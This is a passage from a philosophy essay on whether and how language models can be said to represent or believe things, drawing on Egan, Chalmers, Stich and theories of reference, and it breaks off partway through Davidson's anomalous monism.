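Egan (2018), in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, starts from a system's mechanism, whereas interpretationists start from its behavior and may never learn how it works. She holds that a theory of vision or navigation describes real inner states and what they do, but that the theorist partly chooses what to say those states represent. If she is right, someone who says "the model represents the Eiffel Tower as being in Paris" makes two claims. The first is that the model contains a state with a certain role in how it works, which is true or false like any other claim about a mechanism. The second is about what that state represents, and it depends partly on what the speaker wants to explain.

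### An adding device

Egan uses the example of a device that adds. By her definition, a physical system adds if its states can be paired with numbers so that the states paired with *n* and *m* cause the state paired with *n* + *m*. She divides the pairing into two steps. A "realization function" groups physical states into the types that matter to how the device works, and these types are the vehicles. An "interpretation function" then assigns contents to the vehicles.

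Suppose the device has three wires for each number, and its circuits respond the same way to all voltages above 3 volts and the same way to all voltages below 1 volt. We can write 1 for a high voltage and 0 for a low one, and read each group of three digits as a binary number.

| | First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltages | 0.2, 4.8, 0.4 | 0.1, 4.6, 4.9 | 4.7, 0.3, 4.8 |
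| Vehicles | 010 | 011 | 101 |
| Numbers | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The voltages on the input wires cause the voltages on the output wires, and the row of vehicles describes the same process more abstractly. The numbers 2 and 3 are related to 5 by arithmetic and don't cause anything. The device is useful because its causes and effects match the arithmetic.

We could also read high voltages as 0 and low ones as 1. The same inputs would then stand for 5 and 4, and the output for 2. Every number *n* becomes 7 − *n*, so on this reading the device computes *n* + *m* − 7. By Egan's definition it computes both functions, since both pairings exist whether or not anyone has thought of them. But a theorist still has to pick one to describe the device. The philosopher Michael Rescorla has complained that the mathematics in some psychological models reflects our conventions of measurement. Egan replies that this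 is like thinking a device can add only if it represents numbers in base 10. Her reply deals with changes of notation, but swapping high and low changes the function itself. The describer therefore seems to have some choice even about the mathematics.

The describer has more choice about everyday content. Suppose sensors at the two doors of a hall feed the device, and two people have come in by one door and three by the other. We would naturally say that the output represents five people in the hall. If we connect the same device to two rain gauges, the output represents five millimetres of rain. Egan's "theory proper" includes the circuit, the function it computes, and facts about how its states vary with conditions outside. She thinks this is enough to explain why the device succeeds. "Five people are in the hall" belongs to an "intentional gloss", which relates the theory to what we wanted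 to understand, such as how the hall avoids overcrowding.

### Flies, frog food and small dark things

Many philosophers have hoped to find a natural relation that fixes what a state represents without help from a theorist. Egan considers three proposals. One is that a state means "cat" if cats cause it, but cat-shaped patterns on the retina cause it too, and so might a large rat on a dark night. Another is that a state means whatever it has the biological function of indicating, but defenders of this idea can't agree on the function of states in even the simplest animals. The third is that a state represents what it resembles in structure, as a map does, but any structure resembles many things. Egan argues that scientists attribute contents confidently without having found such a relation, so they must be doing it some other way. She doesn't claim to have proved that no such relation exists.

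A standard example is the state that makes a frog shoot out its tongue. Philosophers have variously said that it represents a fly, frog food, or a small dark moving thing. Egan thinks the answer depends on the explanation we want. "Fly" suits an account of how the frog lives in its environment, while "small dark moving thing" may suit an account of how its visual system works. The choice affects what counts as a mistake. If the frog strikes at a black pellet flicked past it, the state has misrepresented the pellet if it represents flies, but not if it represents small dark moving things.

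This view still limits what content theorists can assign, because they must choose among relations that really hold. For example, a state can represent a stock index only if it follows the index, which requires a causal connection between them, barring an extraordinary coincidence.

The same choice could arise for a language model. Suppose a state becomes active when users ask for help with poisoning someone, and also when a nurse asks which doses of a drug are lethal. The state is wrong about the nurse if it represents that the request is harmful, but right if it represents that the text mentions ways of killing people. Two researchers could agree about all the state's causes and effects and still disagree about whether the model made a mistake. On Egan's view, an engineer who wants to reduce unnecessary refusals has good reason to use the first description, and one tracing the circuit has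 good reason to use the second.

### No vehicles, no representations

Egan is much stricter about vehicles, which she considers as real as genes. Vehicles have their causal roles whatever anyone says about them, so she denies that she is an interpretationist like Dennett.

This has a consequence for Bayesian models of perception, which describe people as using the rules of probability to estimate what is in front of them. Rescorla argues that these models are essentially about representations, because they classify perceptual states by what the states are estimates of. Egan replies that most of these models don't specify any inner states or processes, so they are not yet committed to representations ("no vehicles, no representations"). By the same standard, showing that a model's answers change with new evidence as Bayes' rule requires would not be enough to show that the model represents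 probabilities.

A representational theory in Egan's sense therefore requires at least the second strength of commitment, an inner state that plays a causal role, and it requires the fourth once the theorist specifies the mechanism. It doesn't require a separate state for each proposition. A pattern of activation across many hidden units can be a vehicle if it helps to produce the behaviour and the theorist assigns it a content. But Egan's account is about scientific explanations of capacities such as seeing and reaching, so it doesn't settle how much an engineer commits to by casually saying that the model believes something.

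William Bechtel objects that neuroscientists are trying to find out what inner states represent. In the 1970s they discovered "place cells" in the rat hippocampus, each of which responds when the rat is in a particular region. Treating these cells as representations of places led them to discover others that respond to boundaries or to the direction of the head. Egan accepts that content can guide a search in this way, as a placeholder for a mechanism not yet worked out. She argues, though, that the achievement was to learn what makes each cell fire and how the firing affects where the rat goes. Once we know that, in her view, saying that the cell "represents" a place adds nothing of theoretical importance.

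Her answer is persuasive for many of the questions researchers ask about content. Someone who wonders whether a cell represents a place or the view from that place can turn off the lights and see whether the cell still fires. This experiment tests what causes the firing, and we can describe the result without the word "represent".

### Beliefs and temperatures

Paul Churchland, in 1979, and Lewis both compared propositions to the numbers on a temperature scale, and Robert Matthews later built a detailed theory on this comparison in *The Measure of Mind*. When we say that some water is at 20 degrees, we relate the water to the number 20, but we don't expect to find the number in the water. Similarly, when we say "the model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris", we may be using a proposition to pick out a state of the model without implying that anything in the model is structured like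 the sentence.

Numbers are useful for this purpose because some, though not all, relations between them match relations between temperatures. The number 20 is twice 10, but water at 20°C is not twice as hot as water at 10°C, as we can see by converting the temperatures to 68°F and 50°F. Ratios of temperature differences do stay the same after conversion. A rise from 10°C to 30°C is twice a rise from 10°C to 20°C, and in Fahrenheit the two rises are 36 and 18 degrees.

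A measurement theorist has to say which features of propositions carry over to the states they pick out. Logical relations are good candidates. If a model believes that the tower is in Paris and that Paris is in France, the corresponding states should tend to make it output that the tower is in France. Grammatical structure may not carry over. The sentence "the tower is in Paris" has one part for the tower and another for Paris, but the state it picks out need not. Similarly, latitude and longitude specify a ship's position, but the position isn't made up of a latitude part and a longitude part.

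This blocks a quick argument from the structure of belief reports to sentences in the head. It doesn't show that there are no such sentences, since some things do have parts that match the number we assign them, as a pile of twelve coins does. Fodor also argued, more persuasively, that inner sentences would explain how one thought leads rationally to another. A measurement theorist who does without them needs a different explanation.

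The comparison with temperature also implies more precision than anyone has achieved for belief. Physicists know exactly how to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit (*F* = 1.8*C* + 32) and what stays the same when they do. The rival credences of 0.8 and 0.5 that fitted the chess program's choice may describe the same state on two scales, in which case neither is more correct, just as water at 20°C is also at 68°F. But if evidence from inside the program favours one credence, the two are not equivalent in this way.

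On this view, a belief report still describes a real state of the system, just as a temperature reading measures a real temperature. That state may be undivided, even though many different propositions help to describe it.

### The notebook in the head

Fictionalists say that talk of inner representations is a useful pretence. Toon's *Fictionalism and intentionality* says that we talk about people's memories as if everyone had a private notebook in their head. When we say "Tom believes the train to Exeter departs at 12.03", we pretend that Tom has a notebook with this entry. We do this to say something about his behaviour, such as that he will hurry to the platform at 12.02 and say "12.03" if we ask him. Toon compares this to saying that George's money troubles are a heavy burden, which is a way of talking about his finances and sleepless nights.

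Belief reports can therefore be true or false. The report about Tom would be false if he strolled off to the waiting room at 12.02, just as it would be false to call George's debts a burden if he had won the lottery. Toon accepts that people's behaviour has real patterns and denies only that there is a notebook. His account of ordinary belief reports needs only the weakest commitment.

Toon argues that the idea of something like a notebook in the head makes no sense if we take it literally. Our ordinary concept of representation comes from writing, maps and diagrams, which represent things by social convention, and no conventions apply to what is inside someone's skull. He borrows a distinction from Hans Vaihinger, an early fictionalist. The idea of an object that moves without friction is a "semi-fiction", because it is false but conceivable. The idea of a mass at a point with no size is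 a "real fiction", which physicists use although they can't make sense of it literally. Toon counts inner representations as real fictions. He allows that scientists may eventually develop a technical concept of representation that does make sense, but finds it debatable whether the states it applied to would count as beliefs.

This argument doesn't work for every artificial system. The agents in Smallville have something like a notebook, written in English and subject to the same conventions as any other English text. Toon's argument fits the weights of a language model better, but people who study them usually use a technical concept, roughly that of a state that carries information and affects what the model does. Such states could exist even if the everyday concept is incoherent.

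Critics also accuse fictionalists of "cognitive collapse". If beliefs and imaginings are fictions, they ask, who is doing the pretending? Toon answers that pretence is a public activity with rules, like putting on a play. An actor at the end of a long tour may be thinking about the weekend as he delivers his lines, but he is still pretending to be an inspector. Toon adds that the meaning of public language comes from social norms and not from inner representations, though he doesn't claim to have a theory of how. The actor example shows that someone can pretend without imagining anything at that moment, but it is less clear that a community where nobody ever imagined anything could have plays.

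Mark Sprevak considered fictionalism about scientific talk in *Fictionalism about Neural Representations* (2013), but he didn't endorse it. It would let neuroscientists keep talking about representations without anyone having to explain how a brain state comes to have content. Sprevak objects that the view doesn't avoid that problem, and that fictional representations can't explain what cognitive science needs them to explain. Egan rejects fictionalism because representations are supposed to have effects and fictional things can't cause anything, a reason close to Sprevak's second objection.

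### Goals for thermostats

Chalmers would revise the vocabulary instead. He agrees with the Churchlands that "belief" and "desire" are crude terms, and expects researchers to gradually replace them with better-defined ones. His generalized propositional attitudes are a start. Even a thermostat can have them, and they also cover a mouse's map-like representation of its surroundings, which isn't structured like a sentence. Although we could in principle predict everything an AI system does from its algorithm, Chalmers thinks descriptions in terms of goals and models are still worth having, because people can understand them and they give reasons and generalizations that the algorithmic account may leave out.

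People may read more into a word like "goal" than its new definition supports. McDermott (1976) warned programmers about this in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*. A programmer who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he was supposed to show, and he is the person most likely to be fooled. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and then seeing whether the programmer could convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

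McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics", and Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, gave many newer examples. The lead researcher on the Go program AlphaGo, for instance, said that it was only towards the end of a game that the program "thought it would win". Mitchell extended the warning to the names of tests, such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation. A program may beat people on that test by learning statistical shortcuts to the answers, but the name makes it easy to conclude that the program understands language better than they do.

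To try McDermott's test on the thermostat, we can call the dial setting G0034 and the state of the temperature sensor G0035. The heating runs whenever G0035 is below G0034, and if we turn the dial from 70 to 75, it runs until the room reaches 75. So G0034 does one thing that goals do, because it determines where the system stops. But if someone opens a window, the thermostat won't look for a way to close it. Anyone who expected it to because it "has a goal" was misled by the word. Chalmers doesn't claim that it would, and says that the conditions for generalized attitudes still need precise definitions. Until we have them, knowing that a language model has a goal in the sense that a thermostat does will help us very little in predicting what it will do in a new situation.

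On a podcast distributed by The Transmitter (2025), the philosopher Rosa Cao took a similar view of neuroscience. She was happy for researchers to use "representation" for things that have little to do with mental representations, as long as they didn't switch between the two meanings and pretend to have an explanation. Edouard Machery, another philosopher, thought neuroscientists already distinguish the two meanings.

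Egan is more relaxed about suggestive names than McDermott was. The vision scientist David Marr called a structure in his theory an "EDGE", and she sees nothing wrong with using such a name before anyone knows how the structure works. The two positions are compatible if the researcher then looks for the mechanism and is willing to drop the name if nothing in the system does what it implies.

### If content is only a gloss, why does acting on it work?

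Experimenters often choose where to intervene on a brain or network based on what a state there seems to represent, and sometimes the system then behaves as one would expect from the change in content. That would be odd if the content were only a convenience or a pretence. *Neural Representations Observed* argues that neural representations are as real as neurons because experimenters routinely observe and manipulate them. Drayson (2025) defends the opposite view in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*.

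Egan can agree that experimenters manipulate vehicles. Suppose the hall's adding device closes a barrier when its output reaches six. If we force the output from 101 to 110, the barrier closes, although only five people are inside. Someone who thinks the output represents the number of people would have predicted this, as would someone who thinks it represents the number of times anything has crossed the sensors, or someone who knows only the circuit. The intervention worked because of what the output does, and the gloss was useful because it summarized this correctly.

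A realist may answer that the content is this pattern of causes and effects. Chalmers is sympathetic to something like this, since he treats a state's use as part of what fixes its content, and interventions as a way to test use. A successful intervention is then the evidence we should expect if the state has that content. He and Egan therefore disagree less than their vocabulary makes it seem. They could still disagree about the frog, or about the model that reacts to the nurse's question, because the causes and effects in such cases may not settle which description is right. Further interventions won't resolve the disagreement if both sides already agree about what every intervention would do.

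The measurement theorist can more easily explain what happens when researchers change a model's internal states. Turning an oven from 180 to 200 makes it hotter because higher numbers stand for higher temperatures. Suppose researchers change the state that "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" picks out, so that the model answers "Rome" when asked where the tower is. If its travel directions and its answers about nearby restaurants change to match, the relations between the propositions are a good guide to the relations between the model's states. If only that one answer changes, the proposition was a poor measure of the state. The model doesn't need to contain a sentence for either result to occur.

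Fictionalists find the question harder. If we assert only facts about behaviour when we report a belief, the report doesn't explain why the pretence helps anyone decide which part of a mechanism to change. Toon can point out that physicists get excellent results from point masses, which he also regards as fictions, but physicists can explain why that works. Outside a ball whose density depends only on distance from its centre, gravity is exactly what it would be if all the mass were at the centre. A fictionalist about representations needs a similar explanation, which would presumably mention inner states that vary with what the text says about the tower and affect the model's answers. Those states would be Egan's vehicles, and the only remaining fiction would be that they represent things the way notebooks do.

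## What "belief" refers to if common-sense psychology is partly wrong

Suppose neuroscientists find states in the brain that carry information and guide action, but that don't work the way people have assumed beliefs do. We could say that there are no beliefs and the brain contains something else, or that these states are beliefs and people were mistaken about how beliefs work. Researchers who study a language model may face the same choice. Facts about the model may not settle which description is right, because that also depends on what "belief" refers to.

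### Phlogiston, caloric and Ptolemy's planets

Scientists have faced similar choices before. Ptolemy thought that Mars goes round the earth. Copernicus and Galileo gave a very different account of how it moves, but nobody concluded that the planet Ptolemy spoke of doesn't exist. Chemists did conclude that phlogiston doesn't exist, after Lavoisier explained burning as combination with oxygen from the air. They could have said instead that phlogiston is oxygen, and that they had been wrong to think it leaves a burning thing rather than entering it.

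Ramsey and colleagues call a change of theory "ontologically conservative" if the new theory keeps the old entities or reduces them to its own, and "ontologically radical" if it drops them. One of their conservative examples is temperature. In a simple gas such as helium, the average kinetic energy of an atom is

*E* = (3/2)*kT*,

where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is a constant. Physicists could therefore keep most of what they had said about temperature and add an account of what it is. Caloric was supposed to be a fluid that nobody could create or destroy. But rubbing two things together produces heat for as long as someone keeps rubbing, and nothing in the newer theory behaves like such a fluid.

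Ramsey and colleagues admit that they have no general rule for telling the two kinds of change apart. We have to make what they call a "judgment call" about how different the old entities are from the new ones. They judged that a network like their Network A, which stores all its propositions in the same weights, contains nothing we could identify with beliefs. Someone could accept their description of the network and still think that a belief spread over many weights differs less from one stored separately than molecular motion differs from a fluid.

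Some changes are mixed. Ptolemy counted the sun and moon as planets but not the earth. Later astronomers kept all three objects but changed which ones they called planets. Psychologists might similarly keep most of what we call beliefs and reclassify the rest.

### Descriptions and causal chains

Philosophers have two main theories of how a word gets its reference, and *Against Arguments from Reference* (Mallon, Machery and colleagues, 2009) describes what the versions of each have in common. On the description theory, speakers associate a description with a word, and the word refers to whatever uniquely or best fits that description. If nothing fits well enough, the word refers to nothing. Lewis's account, which defines mental terms by their causal roles, is a description theory.

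On the causal-historical theory, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s, someone introduces a word for a particular thing, and other people learn the word from them and pass it on. The word continues to refer to that thing as long as the chain of speakers is intact. Any description that speakers associate with the word does not fix what it refers to, and may be entirely false. The theory easily explains how Ptolemy could refer to Mars while being wrong about its path.

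Kripke supported the theory with an imaginary case about the mathematician Kurt Gödel. Many people know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose a man called Schmidt really found the proof, and Gödel got the manuscript and took the credit. On a simple description theory, people who know nothing else about Gödel would be referring to Schmidt when they say "Gödel", because Schmidt fits their description. Kripke thought it obvious that they would not be referring to Schmidt.

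### From a false theory to no beliefs

Eliminativists often argue from the claim that folk psychology is false to the conclusion that there are no beliefs. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich examines the gap between these two statements:

- Common-sense psychology makes many false claims about beliefs and desires.
- There are no such things as beliefs and desires.

The argument for eliminativism needs a further premise about reference, which a naive description theory would supply. On that theory, "belief" refers only to states of which almost everything in folk psychology is true, so if no states fit, the word refers to nothing. But Stich thinks this makes eliminativism trivial. Nobody expected common sense to be right about everything, and every current scientific theory probably contains some errors too. If a few errors were enough to stop a theory's terms from referring, we would have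 to conclude that nothing in our present theories exists.

Lewis avoided this result by allowing imperfect fits. Stich replies that many philosophers think even sophisticated description theories are mistaken, and he quotes William Lycan, who prefers a causal theory. Lycan thinks the word "belief" "points dimly toward a natural kind" that only a mature psychology will reveal. A natural kind is a grouping found in nature, such as water or tigers. People referred to water long before anyone knew its chemical composition, and they may likewise have been referring to beliefs without knowing what beliefs are. Lycan expects the kind to be some "information-bearing inner state of a sentient being", which may have few of the properties that common sense gives to beliefs. He would give up large parts of folk psychology without concluding that we have stopped talking about belief.

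Ramsey and colleagues objected in 1990 that on Lycan's view it is hard to see why phlogiston doesn't exist, since we could say that it is oxygen and that earlier chemists were wrong about it. They thought the right theory of reference must lie somewhere between Lycan's and the naive description theory.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because a causal theorist can say that "phlogiston" never referred to anything. On a causal theory, a word refers to a thing only if the two were suitably linked when someone introduced the word. People had handled water, but nobody had a sample of phlogiston. Chemists used the word for a substance that all burning things give off, and no such substance exists.

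But the same answer creates a problem for Lycan. Nobody ever pointed to a belief the way one can point to a pool of water. If people introduced the word "belief" for whatever inner states make us act as we do, they relied on a description from the start, and we have to ask again how much of that description must be true.

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, allows one expression to refer in both ways on different occasions. *The Flight to Reference* (Bishop and Stich, 1998) describes how he applies this to Joseph Priestley, who believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston and called a gas he had produced "dephlogisticated air". In Kitcher's view, Priestley referred to nothing when he meant air with the phlogiston removed, but he referred to oxygen when he meant the gas that he and his mice had just breathed.

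What an engineer refers to when she talks about a model's "beliefs" could vary in the same way. Suppose she says "I have just edited this belief", meaning the state she has changed. On Kitcher's approach, she refers to that state even if it is nothing like a stored sentence. But suppose she says "the model must have a belief about the tower somewhere", meaning a separate record of that one fact. If the model has no such record, she refers to nothing.

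### Why Stich changed his mind

Stich argued against the existence of beliefs in a 1983 book. By 1991 he no longer thought that finding the right theory of reference could settle the matter. He began by asking what would make such a theory right. Philosophers usually test their theories against intuitions about cases like Gödel's. Stich suggested that these intuitions come from a largely unconscious theory of reference that we all use, much as our judgements about grammar come from unconscious rules. Philosophers who propose a theory of reference would then be doing psychology, because they would be trying to describe this unconscious theory.

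People use their everyday theories for everyday cases, so there is no reason to expect those theories to give an answer in every strange case. Stich proposes a test in which people choose a central term from a theory they accept, imagine scientists replacing the theory's claims one by one with incompatible ones, and ask at each step whether the old term referred to anything. He reports that most people who try this lose any clear intuition once they imagine the theory to be seriously wrong.

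If so, and if folk psychology is seriously wrong, there is no fact about whether "believes that *p*" refers to anything, so the eliminativist's claim that it refers to nothing is neither true nor false. But if folk psychology is mostly right, description and causal theories will usually both imply that there are beliefs, and the dispute about reference won't matter.

Stich admitted that he didn't have enough data for a really persuasive defence. *What is Wrong with Arguments from Reference?* (Cohnitz 2007) recounts what happened when he tried to collect some. He told people what Democritus said about atoms, or Mendel about genes, and what modern scientists say, then asked whether the earlier thinker had been referring to the same things. After a preliminary look at about a hundred responses, he gave up because there was so little agreement. A small pilot study can't show that people share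 no principles about such cases, but it makes it harder to assume that they do.

Stich also argued that the answer would be uninteresting even if there were one. The causal chain linking him to his daughter Rebecca when he uses her name is very different from the one linking him to quarks when he says "quark". He thinks such chains have nothing important in common except that our intuitions count them all as reference. Grouping the chains differently would give us another relation, which he calls REFERENCE*. "Belief" might not refer to anything, yet still REFER* to states in a great many people. Stich couldn't see why anyone should care more about reference than about REFERENCE*.

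John Searle and Christopher Gauker persuaded him that something was wrong with this argument, as Cohnitz recounts. The same reasoning would make it uninteresting whether black holes exist, because "black holes exist" is true if and only if "black hole" applies to something. But physicists have good reasons to care about black holes, and none of those reasons depends on why English speakers favour one relation between words and things. Cohnitz thinks the example also counts against the argument from indeterminacy.

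### The flight to reference

Bishop and Stich offer a different diagnosis. They use the phrase "flight to reference" for a pattern of argument with three stages. A philosopher adopts a theory of reference, uses it to show that some word does or does not refer, and then draws a conclusion about what exists. Eliminativists adopt a description theory, argue that "belief" refers to nothing, and conclude that there are no beliefs. Lycan, as Bishop and Stich read him, adopts a causal theory, expects "belief" to refer to some inner state, and concludes that there are beliefs. To reach the conclusion, both sides need a principle such as this:

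For every *x*, *x* is a belief if and only if "belief" refers to *x*.

Bishop and Stich agree that any relation that breaks this principle can't be reference. But neither description theorists nor causal theorists have shown that their favoured relation satisfies it. Suppose that some brain state *s* is at the end of the right causal chain for the word "belief" but doesn't fit the description that people associate with the word. The description theorist's relation breaks the principle if *s* is a belief, because it doesn't link the word to *s*, and the causal theorist's relation breaks it if *s* isn't a belief, because it does. We therefore seem to need to know whether *s* is a belief before we can tell which relation is reference, although the theory of reference was supposed to tell us whether *s* is a belief.

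Some philosophers think that principles like this one are all there is to say about reference. They don't have to show that a more complicated relation satisfies the principle, but they can't use the principle to discover anything about beliefs, because they must decide whether *s* is a belief before they can find out whether "belief" refers to *s*.

Cohnitz defends arguments from reference. He points out that we can test a theory of reference on words other than the disputed one. If a theory gives the right results for thousands of other words, we have reason to trust it about "belief". He thinks it very unlikely that two equally systematic and convincing theories would disagree about this word alone. Bishop answered that we must already know what exists in all those other cases, so arguments from reference could be useful only in a few hard cases. This doesn't trouble Cohnitz, since the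 hard cases may be the ones that interest philosophers. He also maintains that nobody ever made the bad arguments that Stich attacks.

Cohnitz's reply removes the circularity, but it works only if the undisputed cases are similar enough to the disputed one. Description and causal theories can both explain why "tiger" refers to tigers. The cases that would help us choose between them for "belief" are terms from badly mistaken theories, but the people in Stich's pilot study disagreed with one another about those cases.

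### Students in Hong Kong and America

Mallon and colleagues argue that philosophers should give up arguments from reference even if someone can answer Bishop and Stich. They point out that similar arguments appear in many other debates, including the one about race. Some philosophers argue that there are no races because nothing fits what ordinary people believe about race, and others use a causal theory of reference to resist that conclusion. All such arguments depend on the right theory of reference, which philosophers choose by consulting intuitions about cases. That method has a problem if people have different intuitions about the same case.

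An experiment that four of these philosophers published in 2004 suggests that people's intuitions about reference differ. They gave English versions of the Gödel story to American students and to Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong who were fluent in English. Earlier studies had found that East Asians rely more on similarity when they classify things and Westerners more on causation. The experimenters therefore expected the Americans to be more likely to share Kripke's intuition, and they were. Mallon and colleagues also stress that intuitions differ among people within the same culture.

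If two people's words refer in different ways, one might correctly say that language models have beliefs while the other correctly says that they don't. They wouldn't be contradicting each other, and neither could use a theory of reference to correct the other.

Ichikawa, Maitra and Weatherson, in *In Defense of a Kripkean Dogma*, reply that the experiments don't bear on the choice between the two theories, and that testing the theories would require quite different data. They also think the Gödel case matters much less than Mallon and colleagues suppose. Machery, Mallon and colleagues answer that most of this criticism doesn't address their concerns. We also have reason to be cautious about applying the results to the word "belief", because "Gödel" is a proper name, and many philosophers already accept that names and theoretical terms may refer in different ways.

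*The Explication Defence of Arguments from Reference* relies instead on Rudolf Carnap's idea of explication, which means replacing a concept with a more exact one that serves some purpose better. A philosopher could justify a theory of reference in this way without showing that everyone's intuitions agree with it. Pinder (2016) uses a reply of this kind to examine one of Churchland's arguments for eliminativism. The drawback is that people with different purposes might choose different theories, and so reach different conclusions about whether beliefs exist.

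### Can we leave reference out of it?

Jackson (2009), in *Eliminativism and the Theory of Reference*, accepts that many relations hold between words and the world, and that different ones matter for different purposes. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of his exchange with Stich, he argues that when we ask what exists, the only relations that matter are those we need to capture what people assert when they use sentences to express their thoughts. For example, if I tell you there is milk in the fridge, the relation that matters is the one that makes this a claim about milk and gives you a reason to look there. Stich replied that an eliminativist can go through the argument silently, without asserting anything. The reviewer adds that we would then have to ask which of the many relations between *thoughts* and the world matters.

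Jackson's proposal seems to favour taking "belief" to refer to a role rather than to a hidden kind of state found in human brains. If one engineer tells another that a model believes its user is a child, the second can expect simpler answers and perhaps some refusals. She doesn't learn whether the model shares a kind of state with human brains, and the first engineer probably didn't mean to say that it does.

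Michael Devitt is more hopeful than Stich about a scientific theory of reference, because reference is central to linguists' theories of meaning. But he also thinks we should ask directly what exists, without relying on a theory of reference. Chemists gave up phlogiston without one, because they found a better explanation of burning that didn't involve it.

Stich's later view of belief also draws more on psychology than on theories of reference. In *Replies to Critics*, he says that in 1983 he wrongly assumed all serious psychology would gradually become computational. Several flourishing branches of psychology now appear to rely on beliefs and desires, including research on the mistakes people make when they form beliefs and on how children come to understand other minds. He adds that psychologists in these fields may be using a different notion of content from the everyday one, and that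 philosophers have hardly studied the question.

### Does the word extend to machines?

Fool's gold looks like gold but isn't, because "gold" refers to a particular element. An octopus's eye evolved separately from ours, but it is still an eye, because we apply that word to organs that do a certain job. If "belief" works like "gold", a language model may lack beliefs however it behaves, but if the word works like "eye", the model has beliefs as long as some of its states do the right job.

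The answer for people can differ from the answer for machines. Suppose common sense takes beliefs to be separate states with certain causes and effects. Suppose also that brains and language models contain states with roughly those causes and effects, but not separate ones. The agents in the simulated town of Smallville store separate sentences in a file, and for simplicity we can pretend that these sentences fit the common-sense description completely.

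| What "belief" refers to | People | Language model | Smallville agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only states that fit the whole description | No beliefs | No beliefs | Beliefs |
| States that fit it closely enough | Beliefs | Beliefs | Beliefs |
| The kind of brain state that guides human action | Beliefs | No beliefs | No beliefs |
| Any information-bearing state that guides action | Beliefs | Beliefs | Beliefs |

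If "belief" refers only to states that fit the whole description, the program planning a Valentine's party has beliefs but the people who wrote it do not. Few people would accept this, which is another reason to reject the naive description theory.

On a causal theory of reference, whether the language model has beliefs depends on which kind of state the word "belief" is linked to. The states that guide human action belong to many kinds. They are states of neurons, and they may also be instances of a wider kind that a silicon chip could have. Tracing the word back through a chain of speakers to those states doesn't settle which kind it refers to. Lycan's suggestion also leaves the question open. "Information-bearing inner state" could cover much of what goes on in a language model, but he adds "of a sentient being", so a model that feels nothing would have no beliefs even if its states were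 otherwise just like ours.

Everyday belief reports may also be centred on people in that they depend on how closely the subject's other beliefs resemble ours. In 1983 Stich described a woman he called Mrs T, who was deeply shocked by President McKinley's assassination in 1901. In old age she gradually lost her memory. Shortly before her death she could still say that McKinley "was assassinated", but she couldn't say whether assassinated people die, or what death is. Stich argued that we would no longer say she believed that McKinley was assassinated, because her other beliefs had become too unlike ours. If he is right, a language model has the belief only if it can also answer related questions, as many models can. Stich has since become sceptical of arguments that, like this one, rest on a few philosophers' intuitions.

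Chalmers considers the objection that what counts as belief might depend on undiscovered facts about human cognition. If so, Martians or AI systems that seem to have beliefs might have none. He calls this a chauvinistic understanding of belief, and he doesn't think we use the word so narrowly. Even if we do, he says, AI systems can still have what he calls generalized attitudes, which don't depend on the details of human cognition.

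Chalmers's claim about how we use the word is open to the same doubts as other appeals to usage, since people may disagree about Martians as they do about Gödel. His proposal to define new attitudes doesn't depend on that claim, but it means we have to work out again what follows from having one of these attitudes. Chalmers expects AI systems to obey some version of the principle that an agent who wants something does what it believes will bring it about, because he thinks this is plausibly part of what belief and desire are. He accepts that other principles of human psychology may not carry over. For example, people often find it hard to give up a belief they have defended in public, but we couldn't assume this of a model just because it has a generalized belief.

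The reference of "belief" could also change. According to the philosopher Gareth Evans, people once used the name "Madagascar" for part of the African mainland, but we now use it for the island. If people talk about the beliefs of language models for long enough, the word may come to refer to states in those models even if it doesn't now. "Language models have beliefs" would then be true without anyone having learned anything new about the models.

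## How descriptions at different levels are related

Even if a language model has beliefs, we can also describe it entirely in terms of weights and activations, and this description accounts for every output without referring to beliefs. Philosophers say that this description and the one in terms of beliefs are at different levels. We need to know how the two must be related for both to be true, and whether a belief can cause anything if the weights and activations already account for the output.

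### Three levels in one small network

In *Vision* (1982), David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can understand a system that processes information. Consider a network that adds three numbers, each from 0 to 9. It has inputs *a*, *b* and *c*, two hidden units and one output unit:

*h*₁ = *a* + *b*, *h*₂ = *c*, output = *h*₁ + *h*₂.

- At the computational level, we say what function the network computes and why that function suits its purpose. It computes *a* + *b* + *c*, which is what we want if we are totalling three scores.
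- At the algorithmic level, we say how it represents the numbers and what steps it takes. An activation of 3 stands for the number 3. The network adds *a* and *b* to get a sum *S*, then adds *c*.
- At the implementation level, we say what physically carries out the steps, such as circuits on a chip that multiply and add stored numbers.

Another network could add *b* and *c* first and give exactly the same answers, so it would match this one at the computational level but not at the algorithmic level. A belief report that is only about behaviour describes the network at the computational level, while one that requires an inner state also describes something about the algorithm.

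Marr's three levels are distinct from the layers of a network. A layer, such as layer 20, is a stage in the processing, and we can describe it at any of the three levels. The line between algorithm and implementation depends on who draws it. To an electrical engineer, units and weights are an abstract description of voltages. Interpretability researchers usually treat units and weights as the low level, and we do the same in the rest of this section.

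### Supervenience, identity and reduction

Philosophers have proposed several relations between mental and physical descriptions. They call a particular event a "token" and a kind of event a "type".

| Relation | What it says about a model's judgement that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris | What would show that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Supervenience | Any exact physical duplicate in the same surroundings makes the same judgement | A duplicate that judges differently |
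| Token identity | This particular judgement is a particular physical event | A judgement that only accompanies a physical event |
| Type identity | Every judgement with this content is an event of the same physical kind | Two systems that make the judgement through different physical kinds of event |

Supervenience is the weak claim that mental differences never occur without physical differences. It doesn't explain why. Someone could accept it and still think that judgements are separate events that brains or chips necessarily produce. Token identity rules that out, but it doesn't by itself imply that physical duplicates make the same judgements. Type identity implies both supervenience and token identity.

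Ernest Nagel's classic 1961 account of reduction requires laws that link the terms of one theory to those of another, as physicists link temperature to molecular motion. Such links are harder to find for belief if different physical states play the same role in brains and networks.

### Davidson's anomalous monism

Donald Davidson argued in "Mental Events" (1970) that token identity can hold without any strict law linking mental kinds to physical kinds. He called this view anomalous monism. "Monism" means there is only one sort of event, and "anomalous" means no strict laws cover events described in mental terms.

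1. Some mental events cause physical events, or physical events cause them.
2. Whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers the two events under some description.
3. No strict law mentions mental kinds.

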